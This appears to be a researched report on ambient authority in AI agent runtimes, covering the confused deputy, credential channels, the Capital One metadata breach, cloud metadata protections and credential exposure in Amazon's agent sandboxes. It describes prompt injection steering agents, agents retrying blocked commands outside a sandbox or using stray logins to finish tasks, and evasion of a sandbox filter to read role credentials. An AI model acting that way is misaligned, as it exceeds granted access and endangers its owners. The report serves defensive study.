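# Ambient authority in the environments where AI agents run

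## What ambient authority is and where an agent's runtime holds it

Ambient authority is power that a program has because of where it runs or which account it runs under, rather than because someone granted it for the task. A text editor that a person starts on a laptop can open every file the person can open, including files nobody wants edited, because the operating system grants access based on the account running the program. Security researchers have studied the problem since the 1970s. It has become more pressing with AI agents, in which a language model chooses actions such as editing a file or running a command, and other software carries them out.

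An agent works inside a runtime, meaning the processes, files, identities and network in which its tools and code run. The runtime usually holds more authority than the task requires, such as cloud credentials, saved logins and open connections to other machines. Much of it is there for reasons unrelated to the agent. Unintended authority is whatever a program can reach that nobody meant to give it for the task. Engineers try to remove it with a sandbox, a runtime designed to limit what the code inside can affect.

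### Hardy's compiler

The standard illustration is a story that Norm Hardy calls "nearly true" in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). It takes place in about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare offered its customers a compiler, a program that translates source code into something a machine can run. The compiler was in a directory called SYSX. Customers could name a file, and the compiler would write debugging output to it. Tymshare's engineers also had the compiler record statistics on which language features people used, in a file called STAT in the same directory. To allow this, they gave the compiler a permission called the "home files license", which let a program write to files in its own directory.

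The company also kept its billing records in SYSX, in a file called BILL. One customer learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the place for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which checked the compiler's permissions, found the license and opened the file, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy's diagnosis is that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the access of the customer who started it and a license that added access to SYSX. The engineers meant the compiler to use the license for statistics and the customer's access for debugging output. But a request to open a file carried only the file's name, so the compiler couldn't specify which authority to use, and the request succeeded if either one allowed it.

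Extra checks inside the compiler don't help much. The compiler can't refuse file names in other directories, because customers had good reasons to send output there. Refusing SYSX also fails, because the directory didn't exist when programmers wrote the output code, and somebody with proper access might want output in it. Refusing BILL by name means updating the compiler whenever somebody adds another sensitive file. Hardy notes that the output code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when somebody added the license.

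Tymshare responded by adding a system call that let a program "switch hats" to state which of its two authorities it was using. This would have protected BILL, but Tymshare soon found that some programs needed more than two authorities and that some kinds of authority had nothing to do with files. When Hardy last counted, the rule for opening a file contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

A program in the compiler's position is a confused deputy, meaning it is led to use its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. Hardy's preferred remedy is the capability, an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and permits its use. The operators would give the compiler a capability to STAT, and the customer would supply a capability to wherever the debugging output should go. The compiler would write to each file using the matching capability. A customer without a capability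 to BILL could not direct the compiler to write there, even if they knew the file's name. Habitat Chronicles (2017), a programmers' blog, quotes Hardy's summary of the idea as "don't separate designation from authority".

### Doors without keys

The phrase "ambient authority" does not appear in Hardy's paper. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a retelling of the story for the age of agents by the security company Semgrep, credits Mark Miller and Dean Tribble with the term. In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) define it as authority "that is exercised, but not selected, by its user". They picture a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens by itself for anyone entitled to go through. Files work this way on Unix, from which Linux and macOS take their permission rules. A program asks to open a file without choosing a credential to present, and the request succeeds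 or fails.

With keys, the compiler could have used one for the company's files and the customer's key for the customer's output. Miller and colleagues don't claim that this solves the whole problem. A program that tries each of its keys until one fits can repeat the compiler's mistake.

Strictly speaking, a password or access token is a key in this analogy, since a program has to present it. People who write about agents still count the tokens available in a runtime as ambient authority. This wider usage makes sense because many command-line tools look for a login in a few standard places and use whatever they find, so nobody picks the credential for the job at hand. Miller and colleagues also observe that a program can keep track of what a key is for only if it has the context in which the key arrived. That context is missing when keys simply appear on the program's key ring, and a token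 left over in an agent's environment is close to that case.

Tymshare's license also broke the principle of least privilege, which was already in print. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program should run with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The compiler needed to write one file in SYSX, but the license covered the whole directory. Their main reason for the principle was that it limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to audit when somebody misuses a privilege.

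Ordinary operating systems make the rule hard to follow for a single program. As Miller and colleagues explain, these systems attach permissions to broad identities such as user accounts, and every program a person starts gets all of the account's permissions. Mistakes that grant too much access also last a long time. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend denying access by default and listing what to permit, because a mistake then blocks someone's legitimate access, which people notice quickly. If a system instead permits everything it doesn't explicitly forbid, a mistake leaves excess access in place without disrupting normal work. Most of the authority that agents inherit has survived this way, because no failure prompted anyone to check it.

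### The layers of an agent's runtime

*Authority Is Not a String* (2026), a paper on securing coding agents, describes the basic loop of an agent's runtime. The model reads the conversation so far and proposes a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and the inputs to run it with. A separate program, the harness, carries out the call and adds the result to the conversation for the model to read. The model only produces text, so any effect on files or networks comes from the harness and the programs it starts.

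One of those tools is usually a shell, the program that runs typed commands. A shell can start any other program on the machine, so an agent with a shell can do roughly whatever the machine's user can do. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent's harness as a process that opens shells, rewrites files and makes connections "under the operator's identity".

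The shell may run directly on a developer's laptop, in a container or in a microVM. A container is an isolated group of processes that shares the host machine's kernel, the core of its operating system. A microVM is a small virtual machine that has its own kernel and isolates one workload. In a typical hosted version, OpenAI provides a Linux workspace with Python, Node.js and command-line tools, and the customer's application supplies only the task. The surrounding setup often includes a cloud account, through which a company rents its machines and gives each one an identity.

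Each layer passes its access to the layer inside it unless someone restricts that access. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) defines an agent as *A = (M, T, E, P)*, where *M* is the model, *T* its tools, *E* the environment they execute in and *P* the privileges available. Under this definition, the risk begins when *P* exceeds the minimum for the task and the excess reaches the tools. Choosing a different model does not change the privileges in *P*.

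### Five channels

Software on a cloud machine often needs to read from storage or write to a database, and the machine's owner would rather not keep a password on it. Cloud providers therefore run a metadata service, an address inside the machine where software can get facts about the machine and temporary credentials. The credentials let software use the permissions of the machine's role, a cloud identity that the owner assigns to it. The owner usually chooses the role for the machine's main application, but an agent on the same machine inherits it because the service is open to local software in general. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, warns that authentication does not protect this data and that "potentially any software running on the instance" can view it. AWS's *Limit access to the Instance Metadata Service* suggests local firewall rules that block some or all processes from the service,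 but someone has to add them.

Outsiders can sometimes reach the service too, through server-side request forgery (SSRF), a flaw that lets them make a server send requests from its own network position. AWS's *Unsecured Credentials*, an entry in a catalogue of threats, describes this route. The best-known case is the Capital One breach of 2019, which the next section covers.

Environment variables, another channel, are short named values that a program receives when it starts. Developers use them to supply settings, including secret keys, without writing the secrets into source code. A developer sets them in a shell's startup file, or a build system sets them for a job. Every program normally passes a copy to each program it starts, so the agent's shell can hold a key that somebody set months earlier for a deployment script. Moving the original into a secure store doesn't help if the runtime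 then loads it back into a variable. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* states that a secret the operator injects into the environment is still exposed to code the agent writes.

Goel tested the channel with a small agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The agent exposed secrets in all ten runs where the environment contained them and in none of the ten runs where the environment had been cleaned. The second result is nearly guaranteed, since a program can't leak a variable that isn't there. The more useful finding is that the agent completed its task in all twenty runs, and cleaning added only about 23 seconds. A test of one model in one artificial scenario can't show how often agents expose secrets in practice, but in this case the agent didn't need the authority to complete its task.

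A control socket is a local connection point through which a program can command a service. The best-known one belongs to Docker, the widely used software for running containers. Build jobs often need to start containers of their own, so a platform team mounts the host's Docker socket inside the job's container, where it appears as a local file. An agent that later runs in that container has access to the socket too. By default the Docker service runs as root, the account with full control of a machine, and Docker advises that only trusted users should control it. According to *Docker daemon socket is exposed to containers*, a security rule from the monitoring company Datadog, mounting the socket can lead to full control of the host. The socket may therefore give an agent control of the host even if the container's isolation is sound.

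Cached credentials are logins that tools save so that people don't have to type a password every time. Cloud command-line tools, code-hosting tools and package managers keep them, generally in files under the developer's home directory, next to the keys for logging in to remote machines. The developer creates them by logging in and then forgets about them. An agent that runs under the developer's account has the same file permissions as the developer, so those permissions don't stop it from reading the credentials.

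*How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) examines skills, which are bundles of instructions and scripts that users add to an agent. Many frameworks run skills directly on the user's machine, where they automatically get access to environment variables, credential files and the host's network, without separate approval for each credential. A server equivalent of the cached login is the service-account token that a workload uses to identify itself in Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines. By default, Kubernetes places that token in a file inside the container, whether or not the program there needs it.

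The last channel is the local network. A developer's machine runs databases, test servers and control panels that accept connections only from the machine itself, and a company's private network holds internal services that outsiders can't reach. Many of these services require little or no proof of identity, because the people who set them up assumed that anyone able to connect was authorized. An agent's process running on the machine or network can connect too, so it gets the same access.

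Egress control limits which outside addresses a workload may contact. It covers part of this channel, and vendors set it differently. An OpenAI-hosted sandbox allows outbound access by default. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, gives commands no network access by default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. If a user turns on both network access and Codex's optional network proxy, the proxy blocks the machine's own addresses and private addresses until someone adds an exception.

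### The failing test

Suppose a developer asks an agent on her laptop to fix a failing test. The agent has to read and change files in one repository (a project's folder of code and its history). To run the test, it also needs the test runner and the language and libraries the tests depend on. Here is what its shell can reach on a typical developer machine with no sandbox.

| Within reach | Needed for the fix | Left over |
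|---|---|---|
| Files open to the developer's account | The repository, a temporary folder, and read access to the language and libraries | Other projects, private documents, shell startup files |
| Environment variables | Program locations and test settings | Cloud keys, package-publishing tokens, database passwords |
| Cached credentials | None | Cloud and code-hosting logins, keys to remote machines |
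| Control sockets | None, unless the tests start containers | Command over Docker and any other service with a socket |
| Local and private network | A test database, if the tests use one | Other local services, the company's internal sites |
| The internet | None once the libraries are in place | Every public address |
| Metadata service, if the machine is in a cloud | None | The credentials of the machine's role |

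The right-hand column lists the unintended authority. If *R* is everything the process can reach and *G* is what somebody meant to grant, the unintended authority is *R \ G*, the part of *R* outside *G*. Least privilege instead compares *R* with *N*, which is what the task needs. In this example *G* and *N* are the same, because the developer meant to grant only what the fix requires. But if she deliberately gave the agent a deployment key for a job that only involves tests, the key would be in *G* but not in *N*. She would have broken least privilege, but a search for unintended authority would not find it.

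Listing *R* for a real machine is harder than it looks in the table. A later section covers research systems that measure authority, such as *AuthorityLens* (2026), whose test tasks include reading a planted secret from a process's environment.

An ordinary sandbox removes some of what the right-hand column lists. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, specifies how much. As of October 2026, the sandbox is off by default. Without it, Claude Code's manual mode asks before its file tools touch anything outside the starting folder. Anthropic notes that this boundary is only a prompt, so a shell command that the developer approves can still write anywhere her account can.

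With the sandbox on, the operating system lets shell commands write only to the working directory, a temporary directory and any folders the developer adds. Commands also cannot reach the network directly, and the list of domains they may contact starts out empty. They can still read nearly the whole computer, including credential files. Anthropic says there is no built-in list of credentials to block, so the developer has to name the files and variables herself or turn on a setting that blocks access to her home directory. The agent's own file tools run outside the sandbox and follow separate permission rules.

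The default sandbox removes most of the leftover write and network access in the table but almost none of the leftover read access. This is defensible because test runners read files from all over a disk, and a key that a program has read does less harm if the program can't send it anywhere. But the network rule is then the only protection for such keys, and each domain the developer approves weakens it a little.

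A more robust approach is to keep the secret out of the runtime. Claude Code can give sandboxed commands a placeholder, while a credential proxy outside the sandbox adds the real credential to approved requests. OpenAI's cloud version of Codex makes configured secrets available during environment setup and removes them before the agent starts.

### How the leftover authority gets used

An outsider can use an agent's ambient authority through prompt injection, which means putting text in material the agent reads so that the agent follows it as an instruction. A coding agent reads a lot of such material. *Authority Is Not a String* classes the user's request, the developer's system prompt and the user's private settings as trusted, and everything from the repository or from command output as untrusted. All of it reaches the model in one transcript. Hegelich and colleagues connect this to Hardy's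 compiler and its two masters. A coding agent's two masters are the person who installed it and whoever wrote the text it retrieved last.

An agent is harder to fix than the compiler. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". He argues that engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy but can only reduce the risk with a language model. They can prevent SQL injection, an older attack in which input to a website runs as a database command, by keeping instructions apart from data. A language model has no such separation because it only predicts the next piece of text from the text so far, and David C thinks there may never be a full cure for prompt injection. He advises designers to assume that an attacker can use any tool the model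 can use, and to limit the tools with ordinary software. He also likes the rule that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the material it is processing.

Hardy's compiler could use two capabilities correctly because its programmers wrote separate code for each purpose, but a model that holds two capabilities may still confuse what they are for. The benefit for agents comes from the capabilities they lack. In an example from Semgrep, an agent summarising quarterly reports has a short-lived capability to read one folder. An instruction hidden in a report to delete files fails because the agent has no capability to delete anything, though a hidden instruction to write a misleading summary would still work. Goel's experiment is consistent with this. Planted instructions succeeded in nine runs out of ten, and filtering the content only reduced that to five. In the separate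 environment-variable scenario, removing the secrets reduced exposure to zero.

Hostile code can use an agent's access without persuading the model. An agent fixing a test runs the project's test files, its build scripts and any packages it installs, all as ordinary processes with the shell's access. Hardy called this the companion problem to the confused deputy. In his account, a user who runs a program gives it their own authority, which makes Trojan horses possible. A container limits the loss to what someone has put inside it. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs in a development container with the Codex sandbox turned off, a malicious project can take anything available inside the container, including Codex's credentials. It recommends this setup only for trusted repositories.

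An agent can also use leftover authority to complete its task without any attacker involved. In a mild example from Goel's test, the agent used the shell in four of ten baseline runs for work that only required reading and writing files. Removing the shell stopped this. The number of runs that finished the task fell from seven in ten to six in ten, but the sample is too small for that difference to mean much. Obstacles are probably a more important trigger. When a command fails inside Claude Code's sandbox, the model may analyse the failure and retry the command outside it. Anthropic deliberately allows this for tools that can't work in a sandbox, and the user's settings determine who must approve the retry. In a less carefully built runtime, an agent that meets a similar obstacle may find a saved login or an open socket that lets it finish the task, and it has no reliable way to tell whether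 anyone left that access there on purpose.

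## The Capital One breach of 2019 and the cloud metadata service

With the metadata service, developers don't have to leave long-lived keys on cloud machines. Someone has to copy such a key to every machine that needs it and remember to replace it, and people tend to leave old keys in place. According to Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026), 30% of AWS user accounts with an active access key have one that is more than three years old.

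A program that uses a role gets temporary credentials from the metadata service and includes them in its requests to storage or a database. The cloud provider then checks what the role is allowed to do. When the credentials expire, the program gets new ones. AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities* presents this as the service's main benefit, since customers no longer have to write credentials into their software or distribute them by hand.

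The original service's main safeguard was that its address worked only from inside the machine. The service didn't check which program was making a request, or on whose behalf. Credentials can also leave the machine and, as Datadog points out, cloud providers accept requests from the whole internet by design. A thief can therefore use stolen credentials from anywhere unless the owner has added rules about which accounts or networks a request may come from. In 2026, 55% of the organisations in Datadog's AWS sample had such rules, up from 40% a year earlier.

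### What happened at Capital One

Capital One, a large American bank, kept credit card applications in storage rented from AWS. On 29 July 2019 the FBI arrested Paige Thompson, a systems engineer who had worked for AWS in 2015 and 2016. That evening the bank announced that an outsider had obtained data on about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada, as CircleID (2019) reported.

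The most detailed official account is FBI agent Joel Martini's *Complaint for Violation of 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(2)* (2019). Capital One ran a web application firewall (WAF), a program that filters incoming requests to a website. Martini wrote that a mistake in a firewall's configuration let outside commands reach one of the bank's servers and run there. Thompson used this to obtain the credentials of a role whose name ended in "WAF-Role". With those credentials she listed more than 700 storage folders and copied data from some of them.

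Martini did not explain how the credentials left the server. A few days later, Krebs on Security, a news site run by the journalist Brian Krebs, reported an explanation with the help of an unnamed source who had direct knowledge of the investigation. Thompson reportedly got the firewall to relay requests to the metadata service, which returned the role's credentials. This technique is called server-side request forgery. Stephen Schmidt, Amazon's chief security officer for AWS, wrote in August 2019 that the company also believed Thompson had used it, according to CRN's *Senators Urge FTC Probe On ‘Defective’ AWS Cloud Services*. The explanation is therefore well supported, though it isn't in the complaint.

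The firewall was a confused deputy in Hardy's sense. Thompson could not reach the metadata service from the internet, but the firewall could because of its position on the network, and it relayed her requests. The method did not depend on access left over from Thompson's old job, and Krebs wrote that security experts had understood it for years. Prosecutors alleged that she had built software to scan for the same configuration error elsewhere, as Morris (2019) reported in Fortune, and that she had taken data from more than 30 other companies.

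Nobody has published a reason why the firewall could read credit card applications, and the bank's logs suggest that it didn't need to. According to Martini, the role did not list storage folders in the ordinary course of business. The logs also showed that the role had opened one of the stolen files only once between 1 January and 20 July 2019, on the day Thompson copied it. This evidence covers only one file, so it doesn't prove that the role never needed any of the data. But Schmidt's letter also described the permissions as "likely broader than intended", which nearly matches the definition of unintended authority.

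Most of the stolen data came from credit card applications, probably tens of millions of them. The bank had encrypted some fields or replaced them with substitute values, but left names, addresses, dates of birth and credit histories readable. According to Martini, the bank counted roughly 120,000 Social Security numbers and 77,000 bank account numbers in the stolen data. Capital One said no credit card account numbers or login credentials were compromised.

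### 117 days

The bank's logs recorded a first attempt on 12 March 2019 and the copying of data on 22 March. On 21 April Thompson listed the folders again, and a file with the commands and the list of folders appeared on GitHub, at an address that contained her full name. Capital One learned of the file on 17 July, 117 days after the data was copied, when a stranger wrote to its email address for reporting security problems. The FBI arrested Thompson 12 days later.

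Detecting the theft from inside would have been hard, though probably not impossible. Erik Peterson, founder of the cloud company CloudZero, said in TechTarget's *Capital One hack highlights SSRF concerns for AWS* that AWS logs every such request but produces so much data that many customers look at it only after an incident. Requests made with valid credentials also look normal. Still, either of two signs could have raised an alarm. The role was doing something it did not ordinarily do, and some requests came from what Martini believed to be exit points of Tor, a network that hides its users' locations.

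In its *Consent Order* (2020), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, found that Capital One had failed to set up effective risk assessment in or around 2015, before it moved its systems to the cloud. The OCC also criticised the bank's network controls, its safeguards against data loss and its handling of alerts. Internal auditors had missed many of the weaknesses, and the board had not held managers to account for some of those the auditors did raise. The bank paid $80 million and neither admitted nor denied the findings. The order does not mention the metadata service or the firewall's role, so it does little to show which technical failure mattered most.

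The Federal Reserve separately ordered Capital One's board to submit a plan for better risk management within 90 days, CIO Dive reported. Customer lawsuits cost the bank another $190 million, according to Iain Thomson of The Register.

A jury convicted Thompson of wire fraud and computer intrusion, and in 2022 Judge Robert Lasnik sentenced her to time served, about 100 days, and five years of probation, including three of home confinement. Prosecutors appealed, and in March 2025 an appeals court threw out the sentence by a vote of two to one. It found that Lasnik had "overemphasized" her personal history and given too little weight to deterrence, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Cloud Hacker’s Time-Served Sentence Tossed on Appeal* (2025). Prosecutors then asked for 84 months in prison, but in November 2025 Lasnik imposed essentially the same sentence, with 250 hours of community service,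 and kept the order to repay $40.7 million. CyberScoop's *Court reimposes original sentence for Capital One hacker* lists among his reasons that she had not made money from the data or reoffended.

### Three conditions

The theft succeeded because the firewall relayed an outsider's requests to an internal address, the metadata service answered them without checking who had originally sent them, and the role attached to the machine could read customer data. Removing any one of these conditions would have blocked this route to the data.

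Capital One could have configured the firewall properly and given the role fewer permissions, but it had only partial control over the metadata service. AWS already suggested local firewall rules to restrict access to the service, but didn't offer an option to turn it off until November 2019, when it published *Announcing Updates to Amazon EC2 Instance Metadata Service* (2019). Local rules might not have helped much. If the web firewall needed its role for legitimate work, the rules would have had to allow its requests, including the forged ones, which came from the same program.

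The narrower role looks like the best of these fixes because it works no matter how the credentials leak. Peterson told TechTarget that firewalls are never perfect, but that stolen credentials wouldn't matter if they allowed only a few specific actions.

Permissions tend to grow. A former Capital One security worker, who had no knowledge of the bank's settings at the time of the breach, told the same publication that developers who set permissions too narrowly get "flooded with troubleshooting requests", so they grant more access than necessary. Saltzer and Schroeder described in 1975 how people quickly notice missing access but hardly notice excess access. Capital One was better equipped than most to resist this tendency, yet the role used in the breach was still too broad. According to the former worker, the bank had a whole team for AWS permissions and had written its own tool, Cloud Custodian,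 which could flag an over-broad role.

The owner of an AI agent on a cloud machine has fewer options than Capital One had. An agent with a shell can send requests from the machine as part of its normal work, so the relaying condition holds even if no server is misconfigured. An outsider may also influence which requests the agent sends through prompt injection. The owner can't remove this risk by fixing a bug, so the remaining options are to cut off the agent's access to the metadata service or make sure that the role behind it gives access to very little of value.

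### The dispute over the design

Amazon denied from the start that its service was to blame. It told Krebs on Security that a misconfigured web application firewall had caused the intrusion, "and not the underlying infrastructure". Schmidt wrote in his letter that server-side request forgery "was not the primary factor". An AWS spokesperson later argued that Thompson could have used other methods because she already had so much access.

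The critics did not deny the configuration error, but they said the service made an ordinary error far more damaging than it had to be, and that Amazon had known this for years. Peterson had described the problem at a security conference in 2015. He says he recommended a fix to members of the AWS team, "but nothing ever happened". Michael Wardrop, an engineer at Netflix, wrote in a tweet he later deleted that Netflix had asked AWS to copy Google, which required a special header (a labelled line sent with a web request) before its metadata service would answer. Scott Piper, a cloud security consultant, emailed Amazon about the risk more than a year before the breach, according to Fox Business' *Elizabeth Warren pushes for Senate investigation of Amazon over Capital One hack*.

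In October 2019, US senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren took the argument to the Federal Trade Commission. They wrote that Google's protection against these attacks had been mandatory since 2013 and Microsoft's since 2017, and that Amazon "knew, or should have known" that its service was vulnerable and so shared responsibility for the theft (Senator Ron Wyden's office, *Wyden and Warren to FTC*). AWS called the letter baseless. Wyden probably made the better argument in an earlier letter, quoted by Compliance Alliance. If several organisations make similar configuration errors, he wrote, "it is time to ask whether the underlying technology needs to be made safer".

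Cloud providers divide security duties with their customers, and Piper thought AWS was reluctant because it draws that line very strictly. An outsider can abuse the metadata service only through something the customer installed, so on this view protecting it is the customer's job. Requiring a header also risked breaking programs that already relied on the service, dozens or perhaps hundreds of them by Peterson's estimate.

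Amazon is right that the breach needed Capital One's mistakes. Whether a stricter metadata service would have prevented it depends on how much control Thompson had over the server, and public accounts of this differ slightly. If the firewall only relayed her requests, as Krebs reported, a stricter service would probably have stopped her. If she could run commands on the server, as Martini's wording suggests, Amazon has a point about other methods. Krebs's version fits better with Amazon's belief that she used request forgery, since someone who can run commands on a server can send requests from it directly.

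### Amazon's second version

AWS released a second version of the service on 19 November 2019, less than four months after the breach became public. In the announcement, AWS called the first version "fully secure" and described the new protections as an extra layer. However, misconfigured web application firewalls were the first item on its list of problems the new version guards against.

The main change is a session token, which a program must request before it can read anything and then include in every later request. A token lasts up to six hours and works directly only from the machine that obtained it. The program must request the token with PUT, a type of web request that normally sends data and that browsers and websites rarely use. AWS had studied other companies' firewalls and found that the vast majority would not pass on a PUT request, even when misconfigured, so a forged request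 sent through one of them would fail to get a token.

The service also refuses to issue a token if the request has a header that proxies add when they forward requests. This helps with reverse proxies, which are servers that pass outside requests to internal ones. It would have done little with a firewall like Capital One's, because many firewalls of that type are designed to be invisible and don't add the header. The defense against attacks through those firewalls is the requirement that token requests use PUT.

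The last protection is a hop limit. Every network packet carries a counter, and each device that forwards the packet lowers the counter by one and discards the packet at zero. The counter typically starts at 64. For the reply that contains the token, it starts at 1 by default, so the reply can reach a program on the machine but cannot be forwarded any further. This protects the token on machines that someone has accidentally set up as routers.

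AWS also began to label credentials with the version of the metadata service that issued them. Customers can use the label to make a storage folder reject credentials issued by the old version.

According to AWS's analysis of real flaws, these protections stop most forged requests. Some flaws still give an outsider enough control over the server's request to get a token. The token also doesn't identify who is making a request. Software fetches the token for itself, which AWS presents as a convenience because customers don't have to deliver it, but any other program on the machine can fetch one too. Dylan Katz, a security engineer quoted in The Daily Swig's *‘Belt and suspenders’ protections added to metadata services*, called the release a solid improvement but would have liked it to require real authentication and to have been the default before the Capital One breach.

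### Google and Microsoft

Google's metadata service denies any request that lacks a particular header. Google Cloud's *View and query VM metadata* explains that the header indicates the request was sent deliberately to retrieve metadata, "rather than unintentionally from an insecure source". Microsoft's Azure also requires a fixed header and rejects requests marked as forwarded by a proxy, according to Microsoft's *Azure Instance Metadata Service*.

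Requiring a fixed header stops an outsider who controls only the address a server connects to. It fails if the outsider can also add headers, and AWS found many flaws that allow this. AWS therefore argues that its token is always more effective than a fixed header alone, which seems correct. But Google and Microsoft enforced their weaker checks by default, while AWS left the old version of its metadata service switched on alongside the new one, so customers who kept the default settings were better protected on the other two clouds.

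*Introducing Metadata Security Protocol (MSP)* (Shaik, 2025) describes a stricter system that Microsoft made generally available in November 2025. It tries to identify the program behind each request, which a metadata service can't do by itself because it sits outside the machine. Microsoft therefore puts a small agent (a helper program with no AI in it) inside the machine. The helper intercepts each request, uses the operating system's kernel to identify the program that sent it, and signs the request if that program is on an approved list. The metadata service rejects anything unsigned. If the helper crashes or someone bypasses it, requests fail, whereas local firewall rules leave the service open when they stop working.

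| Protection | What it stops | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| AWS, first version | Requests sent directly from outside the machine | Relayed requests, and any code on the machine |
| AWS, second version | Most relayed requests, and replies routed off the machine | Relays that give an outsider nearly full control of the request, and any code on the machine |
| Google's required header | Relays where the outsider controls only the address | Relays that let the outsider add headers, and any code on the machine |
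| Microsoft's header and refusal of forwarded requests | The same, plus proxies that mark what they forward | The same as for Google |
| Microsoft's new protocol, with a list of approved programs | Requests from programs that are not on the list | Whatever an approved program does on someone else's behalf |

### How many machines enforce the second version

The best public figures come from Datadog, which counts how many of its customers' AWS machines refuse the old version of the metadata service. Datadog rightly counts a machine that accepts both versions as unprotected, since an attacker can use the weaker one.

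Datadog's *State of AWS Security* reported that 93% of machines did not enforce the second version in 2022, three years after its release. Datadog later reported that the share enforcing it reached 21% in 2023 and 32% in 2024. Tafani-Dereeper's *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study* puts the 2025 share at about half, with older machines less likely to enforce it. Datadog's November 2026 edition has no new figure.

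These numbers come from organisations that pay for a monitoring service, so the share across all AWS customers could well be lower. The 2024 edition of Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* also suggests that organisations with many machines enforce the second version on a smaller share of them. The average organisation enforced it on 47% of its machines that year, compared with 32% for all machines taken together.

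Half of all machines after six years is slow adoption for a free setting that AWS recommends. The default explains much of the delay. Old machines keep their original settings, and leaving them alone breaks nothing, whereas switching off the old version might break a program that still uses it. AWS provided a counter of how often a machine's software calls the old version, so that owners can tell when it is safe to switch. AWS has since been moving towards making the second version standard, but according to its *Instance Metadata Service (IMDS) v2*, machines from before mid-2024 may still accept the first.

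### Code that is already on the machine

Full adoption would not protect against a hostile program running on the machine. Amazon's original service, its second version, and the Google and Microsoft services with header checks all respond to a local program that sends a correctly formed request. AWS acknowledges that attackers can extract credentials by running code or having some other presence on a machine, as well as through forged requests. Datadog describes Shai-Hulud, a family of malware that spreads through software packages and collects credentials from cloud files, secret stores and the metadata service. Datadog also reports that autonomous agents have combined exposed metadata with over-broad credentials in intrusions lasting several days. A later section covers the agents that took a server's credentials at Hugging Face in July 2026.

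AI agents are normally in this situation, because an agent's shell and everything it starts are local programs. The session token doesn't stop the agent, because the standard AWS tools fetch one automatically. An agent that runs such a tool for an innocent reason may use the machine's role without the model ever handling a credential.

Microsoft's newer protocol is the only one of these designs that addresses the problem, and it requires some work from the owner. It is optional because nearly every Azure machine uses the metadata service and stricter rules would break some of them, according to Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about MSP*. Microsoft notes that even with the protocol on, the default authorisation leaves the service open to all users until the owner supplies an allowlist. Shaik recommends first running the protocol in monitoring mode to see which programs use the service,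 then building the list from the results. This is sound advice for a server that does the same thing every day, but it is harder to follow for a coding agent, whose programs change with each task. If the list includes a general cloud command-line tool that the agent is allowed to start, the agent still has the role.

So the choice of role matters more for an agent than the version of the metadata service. If the task doesn't involve the cloud account, the owner can attach no role or turn the service off, which AWS has allowed since 2019. If the task does need cloud access, the role should cover only that task, not other work on the machine. This is harder when the agent's sandbox is itself a cloud product with a metadata service inside it, as Amazon's was.

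## The metadata service inside Amazon's agent sandboxes

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is a set of AWS services for building and running AI agents. AWS released a preview in July 2025 and opened it to all customers that October, according to Gebala's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), a cloud engineer's account of his own tests. Its Code Interpreter service runs code that an agent has written. For example, if a user uploads a spreadsheet and asks for statistics, the agent writes a short program to calculate them instead of guessing, and Code Interpreter runs it and returns the output.

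Nobody reviews this code before it runs. An outsider may have influenced it through prompt injection, or it may load a hostile package from among the more than 270 third-party packages that the security company BeyondTrust (2026) counted in the interpreter. AWS therefore gives each session its own microVM and destroys it when the session ends. The microVMs run on Firecracker, the software behind Lambda, AWS's service for running short programs. In the findings below, no program broke out of its microVM.

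### An identity for untrusted code

Customers wanted the code to work with their files in S3, AWS's storage service, and according to BeyondTrust, AWS treated this as a key requirement. A platform can meet it by copying the files into the sandbox or attaching a folder from outside. AWS instead let the code send requests directly to S3, which normally requires credentials for private data. Customers can therefore attach a role to an interpreter, and a metadata service inside the microVM supplies the role's temporary credentials, much as one does on an ordinary AWS machine.

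The metadata service is convenient because it lets standard AWS tools work inside the sandbox without any setup. But while an ordinary machine mostly runs software that its owner chose, the interpreter exists to run code that nobody has checked, and the metadata service gives that code the same credentials as the chosen software.

AWS offers a built-in interpreter with the most restrictive settings, and customers can create others, each with its own role and network mode, according to AWS's *Resource management*. Public mode gives the code access to the internet. Sandbox mode is supposed to limit the code to S3. VPC mode connects the interpreter to the customer's private network, where the customer's rules apply.

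The role is optional for an interpreter and for AgentCore's browser service, as BeyondTrust's *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation* explains. It is mandatory for the Runtime service, which hosts the agent's own program, and for Harness, a ready-made agent built on Runtime.

### Credentials readable in sandbox mode

In 2025, Sonrai Security's *Sandboxed to Compromised* reported that code in a sandbox-mode interpreter could read the credentials of the interpreter's role. AgentCore had a filter that rejected some code mentioning the metadata service, but Sonrai found it easy to evade. Like others in this section, Sonrai sells software for managing cloud permissions and so has a commercial interest in such findings, but AWS did not dispute this one.

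Sandbox mode blocks connections to most AWS services, so a role with broad permissions can look harmless. For example, code in the sandbox can't list every machine in the account, even if the role permits it, because it can't reach the service that lists them. But anyone who obtains the role's credentials can use them outside the sandbox with all of the role's permissions. The credentials can get out without a network connection, in the program's output, which the interpreter returns to whoever requested the run.

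Sonrai was mainly concerned with people who already have some access to a company's AWS account. Anyone with permission to run code in an interpreter could obtain its role, including permissions that nobody had given them directly. The interpreter would then be a confused deputy that hands over the role's credentials instead of only acting on the person's behalf. This is difficult to detect because AWS's main audit log leaves out interpreter runs by default, and it attributes anything done with the stolen credentials to the interpreter.

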